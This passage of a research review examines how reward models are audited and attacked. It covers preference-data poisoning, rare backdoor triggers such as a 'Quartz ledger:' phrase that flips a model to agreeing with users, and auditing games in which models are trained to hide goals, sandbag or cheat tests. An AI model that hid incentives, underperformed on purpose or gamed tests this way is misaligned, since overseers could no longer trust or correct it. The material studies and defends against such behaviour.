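In one case, a user wanted ads of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both preferred response B, as the human experts did. Their reasons were quite different:

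| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | Missed | Matched |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit these ads | Missed | Missed |
| A's ads are over 100 characters | Missed | Matched |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Matched |

o3-mini gave response B credit for a heading that promised ads "Under 100 Characters", but it didn't check their length. It also liked the emojis.

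A broad reason could match several human ones at once, so Wang and colleagues let each reason count only once. If s(i, j) is the match score between human reason i and model reason j, the total for a case is

S = max Σ s(i, j),

where the sum runs over matched pairs and the maximum is over all one-to-one matchings. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the model recovers:

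RC = (1/N) Σ Sₖ / nₖ,

where N is the number of cases, Sₖ is the total for case k and nₖ is its number of human reasons. On the ads, o3 scores 3/4 and o3-mini scores 0/4. In the evaluation every model could list only a fixed number of reasons, such as five, so a long list couldn't raise the score.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4. Overall, o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. The choice of language model for the matching hardly affected the scores. A valid reason earns nothing if it isn't on the human annotators' list, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that the other reasons were wrong.

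The study calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The phrase usually refers to an AI system that behaves well during training to pursue other goals later, and nothing in the study shows an intent to deceive. The heading and the emojis may really have swayed o3-mini, in which case its explanation faithfully described a poor judgement.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

Training a reward model on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues did this, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and vague claims that nobody could check became more common. A developer who watched only the accuracy of the verdicts wouldn't have noticed, because accuracy rose almost exactly as it did in a model that kept giving good reasons.

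Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found something similar using reference explanations written by Gemini 3 Pro. They measured how often a correct verdict came with reasons that missed the point of the reference. On HelpSteer3, training on verdicts alone raised this share from 40.0% to 46.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model but lowered it slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, for an 8-billion-parameter model, so such training doesn't always make the reasons worse.

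Wang and colleagues' remedy multiplies two rewards:

R = R_reasons × R_verdict.

R_verdict is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_reasons is average precision, which is higher when the reasons that match human ones come early in the model's list. It is the sum, over the matching reasons, of the share of the list up to that point that matches, divided by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42, if only the model's first and third reasons match, and (1 + 1)/4, or 0.5, if only its first and second do.

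The model therefore gets a reward only if its verdict is right and at least some of its reasons match. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the model began giving verdicts that contradicted those reasons. This is perhaps the clearest sign in the study that written reasons don't have to determine the verdict, even when they come first.

The multiplied reward worked well by the study's own measures. The benchmark scores in the table are for the larger of two reward models, which has 30 billion parameters. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices subtle errors and ignores style, and JudgeBench tests it on hard knowledge and reasoning questions.

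| Measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Accuracy, RM-Bench | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy, JudgeBench | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Lai and colleagues gave their reward models a point only if both the verdict and the reasons passed. This cut the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons to 29.2% for the larger model and 34.6% for the smaller one.

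### Reasons that only look human

Rationale consistency measures how well a reward model's written reasons match people's, so it doesn't show what caused the model's verdict. A model could raise its consistency score by judging responses more as people do, or by learning the reasons people tend to write. The training prompt even asks the model to predict which response "human expert annotators" will favor and to list reasons.

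Consistency rose by 12 points on HelpSteer3, the source of the training reasons, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing, where different annotators had written the reasons. This suggests that some of the improvement may have come from the model learning how HelpSteer3's annotators explain themselves. Still, the model did much better on creative writing than the one trained on verdicts alone.

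The human reasons aren't a complete record of why the annotators chose as they did, either. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only comments about specific faults in the responses and remove subjective ones. An annotator who liked being agreed with probably wouldn't write that down, and if they did, GPT-5 might well remove it.

Suppose an annotator prefers the flattering answer about the Great Wall and complains that the correction is too long and sounds cold. A reward model gets full marks if it picks the flattering answer and gives the same two reasons. If it picks that answer but its only stated reason is that the answer agrees with the user, it gets no marks, because the annotator didn't give that reason. In this case, training rewards the model for preferring agreement while mentioning only length and tone.

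Someone who controlled the reference reasons could deliberately train a reward model to hide a harmful incentive, by pairing choices that favor flattery with reasons that sound responsible. This would be similar to adding a loss term that falsifies a saliency map. No one appears to have published such an attack on a generative reward model.

Wang and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that the written reasons make no difference to the verdicts. Reward models with better reasons also gave better verdicts on benchmarks they hadn't trained on, and they were more useful for training chatbots. A chatbot trained with the verdicts-only reward model scored 62.0% on a creative writing benchmark, while one trained with the reward model that gave better reasons scored 69.1%. On hard general prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

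Rewarding the reasons helped, which would be hard to explain if they had no effect on the verdicts. Counting the characters in an ad, for example, probably helps a model choose the ad that fits the limit. The improvement is decent evidence that the reasons affect verdicts on average, but much weaker evidence about any particular preference. A reward model could judge code and word limits more carefully and still favor flattery when two answers are otherwise equal.

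Lai and colleagues compared two public models used as generative reward models. The models had similar accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.7% and 74.1%, but the first gave wrong reasons for 59% of its right verdicts and the second for 40%. When the same chatbot was trained with each, its reward rose steadily in both cases, but its performance on other tests collapsed with the first reward model and kept improving with the second. A developer who compared only the reward models' accuracy would not have foreseen this difference. The two models also differ in other ways, so the wrong reasons may not have caused the collapse.

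Sun and colleagues object that matching a reference explanation doesn't show that the reasons support the verdict. Their method, DeCert, checks whether each claim follows from evidence in the responses, whether the reasons cover the differences that matter, and whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. It doesn't use reference explanations.

The last check assumes the worst about anything the reasons leave out. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and tone a weight of 0.4, and each comparison runs from −1 to 1, where positive values favor the chosen response. A reward model picks the flattering answer and writes only that it is warmer. If that establishes an advantage of at least 0.5 on tone, the worst case is

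0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.4.

The result is negative, so the stated reasons don't justify the choice. This check would expose the gap that rationale consistency missed in the earlier example, where the annotator complained about length and tone.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with DeCert scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% for one trained on the same data using verdicts alone. It also changed its verdict less often when the two responses swapped places. But DeCert, too, checks only whether the reasons could justify the verdict. A reward model could pass every check and still have chosen the response because it agreed with the user, as long as there was a good argument for that response.

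### What happens when a grader sees only the text

Ferreira and colleagues presented two experiments at ICLR 2026, including the one described earlier on maths problems with forbidden solutions. In both, the policy wrote the explanations, not the reward model. The policy was Llama 3.1 8B, and the reward models were two Skywork models that gave only a score.

The other experiment used sentences with a missing pronoun. In one, a client calls a toolmaker after hearing good things about "his" or "her" service. The prompt told the policy not to rely on stereotypes about occupations. To test whether it did so anyway, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the occupation with a neutral word such as "person" and measured how much the answers changed.

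With one answer per question, the policy chose the stereotyped pronoun 56.7% of the time when given the occupation and 49.1% when not, a gap of 7.6 points. When the larger reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the gap grew to 20.9 points, but the share of explanations that acknowledged using a stereotype rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

The maths result is less clear. Picking the best of 16 answers raised accuracy, but much of the gain came from choosing better answers rather than from greater use of the forbidden solution. Accuracy without the relevant solution also rose, from 56.4% to 78.6%, and the gap between accuracy with and without it shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. The gap also had little room to grow, since accuracy with the solution was already close to 100%.

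They then trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each question, the reward model scored ten answers, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. In seven of eight comparisons, the policy depended more on the forbidden cue after training, while its acknowledgements grew more slowly or fell. When they used the larger reward model and took the policy's most likely answer to each question, the gap on pronouns rose from 4.8 to 17.6 points, while the corresponding gap in acknowledgements rose only from 12.1 to 16.7.

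The reward model favored correct answers and marked down those that openly broke the instructions, without hiding anything. A correct answer that broke the instructions silently was therefore rewarded for being correct and avoided the penalty.

### Telling the grader what the policy used

Ferreira and colleagues' remedy is to give the reward model the missing information. They run the policy a second time with the cue removed. If the answer changes, they add a disclaimer such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the original response before the reward model scores it. They call this causal attribution because they change the suspected cause and observe the effect.

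A stricter version adds the disclaimer only if the original answer also matched the one the cue suggests (the correct solution or the stereotyped pronoun). This avoids flagging answers that changed for unrelated reasons, but it requires knowing which answer the cue suggests.

The table shows the share of explanations that were unfaithful after training with the larger reward model. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the policy gave the cued answer only when the cue was present and didn't acknowledge using it.

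| Training | Maths | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| With disclaimers, any changed answer | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| With disclaimers, stricter version | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The remedy worked well on pronouns but only modestly on maths. The size of the original problem also depended on the reward model. Training with the smaller one left the share of unfaithful explanations on pronouns almost unchanged, at 13.2%.

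In the best-of-16 test, the stricter version removed 71% of the gap on pronouns and 41% of the gap on maths. Adding the disclaimer to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from attaching it to the right responses. The disclaimers mainly led the reward model to choose answers that didn't depend on the cue. This is useful, but the selected explanations acknowledged the cue about as often as before, so they weren't noticeably more honest.

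Rewarding generative reward models for their written reasons creates a similar pressure, because a grader that matches those reasons against a human list also checks only text. No published study seems to have measured whether this makes the models conceal a cue that affected their verdicts. A developer could adapt the remedy by removing flattery from a response with a counterfactual rewrite. If the verdict flips but the original reasons never mentioned flattery, the developer would withhold the reward for good reasons.

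The developer would have to suspect flattery first. Ferreira and colleagues knew which cue to remove because they had put it in the prompt or chosen sentences that contained it. They suggest having a language model find and remove sensitive features, but the model would still work from a list someone wrote in advance.

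## Planted preferences and tests that rewrite the answer

An auditor can test an explanation of a reward model by changing one feature of a response and checking whether the score changes as the explanation predicts. Ferreira and colleagues tested their policy in a similar way.

Rewriting a response to change one feature is a more direct test than most, and an explainer trained on the results gives better explanations. But the rewrite often changes more than the intended feature, and the test misses a harmful preference if the reward model behaves well on every prompt the auditor tries. Someone who tampers with a small part of the training data can plant a preference that ordinary prompts rarely reveal.

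### How little tampering it takes

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who can reverse some of the annotators' choices but can't write new responses. The attacker wants to raise or lower the reward model's score for one particular response. The researchers chose hard targets, such as raising the score of the response ranked lowest by a reward model trained on unaltered choices. They measured success as the share of other responses whose scores the target then matched or beat.

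| Task | Choices reversed | Success in raising the target |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product recommendations | 5% | 100% |
| Simulated robot (Hopper) | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots (Reacher and Walker) | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

The chatbot dataset has about 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is roughly 90 of them. The reward model's accuracy on other comparisons hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the attack. Wu and colleagues think this dataset is so vulnerable because it repeats many of the same prompts and responses, so reversing a few comparisons can change most of the evidence about one response. They ran the chatbot experiment only once because of its cost.

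The planted preference also carried over to the policy. Before the attack, a chatbot trained with RLHF gave a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. That rose to 93% when the attacker reversed 1% of the choices and 99% when the attacker reversed 5%.

The researchers tried three defences on the chatbot task: removing unusual comparisons, removing those that the reward model fitted badly, and adding randomness to the labels. None had a significant effect, even against the 0.3% attack. Adding randomness worked best on product recommendations, where it cut the success rate of an attack on 10% of the choices from 100% to about 60% when the aim was to raise a target and 40% when it was to lower one.

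Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators and taking a majority vote on each comparison. This seems sensible, since the data for their chatbot task came from a collection of about 330,000 question-answer pairs labelled by only 70 people, so four dishonest annotators could have corrupted nearly 6% of the collection.

Raising the score of one response is easier than teaching a general preference such as flattery, and later results are more mixed. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor in a language model trained with DPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make models criticize AI whenever the topic came up. The models learned to prefer the critical response on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but wrote such responses less reliably on new prompts. *Efficient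 Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that an attacker who can only add comparisons, not reverse existing ones, may need to add many.

How much tampering an attack needs depends heavily on its goal and on what the attacker can change. None of these attacks tried to falsify an explanation, and an attacker may not need to if the audit never tests the planted preference.

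### Adding and removing a feature

Suppose an auditor compares the polite answer that agrees about the Great Wall, which scores 2.1, with the curt correction, which scores 0.1. One explanation is that the difference is due to politeness. To test this, the auditor makes two counterfactual rewrites, adding politeness to the correction and removing it from the answer that agrees. If the explanation is right, the correction's score should rise and the other answer's score should fall.

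| Suspected feature | Added to the losing answer | Removed from the winning answer |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.1 → 1.8 |
| Agreement | 0.1 → 1.8 | 2.1 → 0.4 |

Politeness passes both tests because the reward model gives it 0.3 points. But that is only 15% of the 2-point difference between the answers, and agreement accounts for the other 85%. An auditor who checks only the direction of each change would accept an explanation that is true but leaves out the main incentive.

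Contrastive explanations, an earlier method introduced by Jiang and colleagues in 2024, start from a fixed list of qualities such as correctness, clarity and informativeness. A language model rewrites the responses to vary each quality, and the explanation lists which rewrites changed the reward model's preference. As He and colleagues point out, this method can't reveal a preference based on a quality that isn't on the list, and every new pair of responses needs new rewrites.

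### Rewriting twice

Language models rarely change only what they are told to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o almost always corrects typos while rewriting, whatever else it is asked to do. If the reward model gives higher scores to clean spelling, the change in score will reflect both the requested edit and the corrected typos.

Their solution is to rewrite the response a second time, restoring the original feature, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Suppose the flattering Great Wall answer contains typos, and that fixing them adds 0.5 points:

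| Version | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, agrees with the user | Yes | 2.1 |
| First rewrite, corrects the user | No | 0.9 |
| Second rewrite, agrees again | No | 2.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that agreement is worth 1.2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, 1.7, because neither has typos. For a response y that has the feature, the estimate is

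r(x, y″) − r(x, y′),

where y′ is the first rewrite and y″ is the second. The method averages this difference over many responses.

Reber and colleagues proved that the average is correct if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on whether the model is adding or removing the feature, and if those side effects influence the score separately from the feature. They present the theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can work, not as a guarantee that they will.

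The first assumption is doubtful for flattery. A language model asked to make an answer agree with the user might also make it warmer, and one asked to remove the agreement might make it colder. Rewriting twice would then count the reward for warmth as reward for agreement.

Testing in both directions, by adding a feature and by removing it, has the same weakness. It gives some protection against typos, because correcting them raises the score of both rewrites, so an irrelevant feature could pass when added but would fail when removed. But extra warmth that is added and removed along with agreement could make agreement pass both tests.

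### Training an explainer on the results

RewardExplainer, the system He and colleagues built, doesn't need a fixed list of qualities. It trains a language model to suggest its own explanations and uses rewriting tests to improve them:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller language model, the explainer, learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer suggests several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs.
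3. Another language model finds the phrases that show each suggested feature. It then adds the feature to the losing response and removes it from the winning one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores the rewrites, and DPO trains the explainer to favor explanations that passed both tests over ones that didn't.

In one example, the prompt states that "FM systems are used for entertainment" and asks what is used for entertainment. The suggested explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that first clarify the source of their information. Adding "According to the statement" to the losing answer raised its score from −1.820 to −0.621, and removing the phrase from the winning answer lowered its score from 2.266 to 0.863. The explanation passed both tests, but each change was only about a third of the difference between the two answers' original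 scores.

The researchers tested the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed both tests when the explainer was Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.05 | 35.57 | 32.33 | 48.44 |
| Skywork | 23.10 | 35.00 | 27.14 | 41.43 |
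| RM-Mistral | 19.22 | 38.11 | 37.96 | 42.86 |

The feedback clearly helped, although the gain for RM-Mistral was small. For every reward model, over half of the explanations still failed at least one test. Some passes are probably luck, because about a quarter of explanations would pass both tests if rewriting moved each score up or down at random.

He and colleagues also gave another language model one explanation at a time and asked which of the two responses fitted it better. For FsfairX, this model picked the response that the reward model preferred 73.56% of the time before the feedback and 91.56% afterwards. The test is fairly easy, because the explainer already knew which response had won and only had to name something more noticeable in it. "Politeness" would count as a correct prediction for the Great Wall pair.

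### When the rewrite improves the answer

A rewrite can raise a score for a reason that the explanation doesn't mention. One prompt asked why cattle can fly. The losing response was muddled, saying that cattle have wings "or the ability to fly" but aren't naturally capable of flight. The suggested explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that put the answer before any background. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start raised the score from 0.297 to 3.031. But this also added a clear, correct answer that the response had lacked, and the score may have risen because of that rather than the answer's position.

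He and colleagues had two language models grade how well the rewrites changed the feature and left everything else alone. The average grades were above 9 out of 10. This is encouraging, but the test covered only 50 pairs of responses, and a judge may miss a side effect that changes the reward model's score.

Training on the test results could make this problem worse, because the explainer learns to favor whatever passes, including features that are hard to add without also improving the answer. The researchers used different rewriting models for training and evaluation, which should stop the explainer from exploiting the quirks of one model but not from exploiting side effects common to both.

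Even so, the tests can expose a bad incentive, such as rewarding the appearance of careful work when the work is wrong. In one example, RM-Mistral compared two answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The winning answer worked through several steps and concluded that v = 24, while the losing one just stated that v = 4. Both are wrong, since v = −1. One suggested explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to step-by-step solutions. Removing the steps from the winning answer lowered its score by 3.586 points, more than the original 2.421-point gap between the two answers.

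### Training the incentives away

He and colleagues next used the explanations to repair the reward models. They looked for pairs on which a reward model disagreed with people, and kept the explanations that passed both tests. For RM-Mistral, they used 50 pairs and found six suspicious preferences, including padding, formal language and repeating back the user's details.

They then built new training pairs by having GPT-4o add one of these features to a response that people had rejected, leaving the preferred response unchanged. Another call to GPT-4o checked that the preferred response was still better. Training on these pairs teaches a reward model not to be swayed by the feature. They mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary comparisons, and trained a control model on the same total amount of ordinary data.

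The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks mislead reward models, and on its flattery category alone. It also shows accuracy on JudgeBench, which tests general ability.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | Flattery only | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.22% | 68.57% | 58.57% |
| | Ordinary data | 74.77% | 66.19% | 59.43% |
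| | Targeted data | 77.84% | 72.38% | 60.29% |
| RM-Mistral | None | 70.22% | 77.62% | 63.51% |
| | Ordinary data | 76.22% | 72.38% | 61.60% |
| | Targeted data | 78.70% | 78.57% | 62.18% |
| Skywork | None | 76.94% | 79.52% | 70.69% |
| | Ordinary data | 77.56% | 76.19% | 71.47% |
| | Targeted data | 77.97% | 77.14% | 70.29% |

In the control, ordinary data alone produced more than half of the overall improvement for each reward model, but it made all three worse on flattery. The targeted data more than made up for this in FsfairX and RM-Mistral, while Skywork still ended up slightly worse on flattery than it began. The explanations therefore seem useful for repairing reward models, though they are far from a reliable fix for flattery.

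### Preferences that rarely appear

Nobody had trained these reward models to defeat the tests. Someone who wanted to do so could make a reward model behave well except when a rare trigger appears. If the trigger is present in a fraction p of prompts, a random sample of n prompts contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 prompts, a sample of 10,000 prompts has only about a 9.5% chance of including it. An auditor who wants a 95% chance needs about 300,000 prompts, or roughly 3/p, where p is the fraction of prompts that contain the trigger.

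Testing one suspected feature in both directions on that many prompts takes 600,000 rewrites. The auditor must also look at individual results, because a 1.7-point bonus for agreement that appears only when the trigger is present would raise the average effect over all prompts by 0.000017 points.

These numbers assume that the trigger sometimes appears in ordinary prompts. An attacker can instead choose a phrase that nobody would normally write. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. It gives the right answer even if the user suggests a wrong one, but agrees with the user if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". An auditor testing prompts would have to guess this phrase, and a vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million ordered pairs and 8 trillion sequences of three. The paper's title suggests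 that the auditor would do better to look for the trigger in the weights.

A trigger in the prompt can't affect what a policy learns from a reward model unless it appears in the training prompts. A developer who has those prompts can check all of them instead of a random sample, and pay particular attention to any that came from outsiders. This check wouldn't protect a developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses for real users, because a user could type the trigger.

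Finding a prompt that contains the trigger is probably the hardest part. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also used its sparse autoencoder features to highlight the words that influenced a backdoored reward model. When the text contained the trigger, the method consistently highlighted it. But the researchers already knew the trigger, as they did in the paper's other backdoor experiments.

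### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and others try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a language model they had trained to exploit the flaws of reward models and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. It also describes another game from 2025, in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

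Four teams are too few to show which tools help, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or deferring to users who are wrong, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

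| What the agent could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that had the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that had the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that supplied the start of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Averaged over five tools that give access to a model's internals, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but fell slightly on those with stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. With one model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoder features and 1 of 16 without them.

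The agent sometimes missed a behavior even when it had evidence of it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A person reading labelled features from a reward model could easily make the same mistake.

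The most relevant case for rare triggers is a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behavior. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent could then test how it treated them. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

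An auditor can't do this with a reward model that only returns a number. It might work on a generative reward model or on the language model underlying the reward model, but testing the underlying model would reveal nothing about a trigger planted later. The agent in these experiments ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so current agents may do better.

Auditors also face a theoretical limit on what they can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier from every efficient test that only queries the model. For certain simple networks with random features, they proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor even from efficient tests that use the weights and training data, assuming that certain lattice or hidden-clique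 problems are hard to solve.

The second construction requires control over the random numbers used in training, so someone who only supplies preference data can't use it. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably leave detectable traces in the model. An auditor who can inspect the weights may therefore have a better chance against a dishonest annotator than against a dishonest developer.
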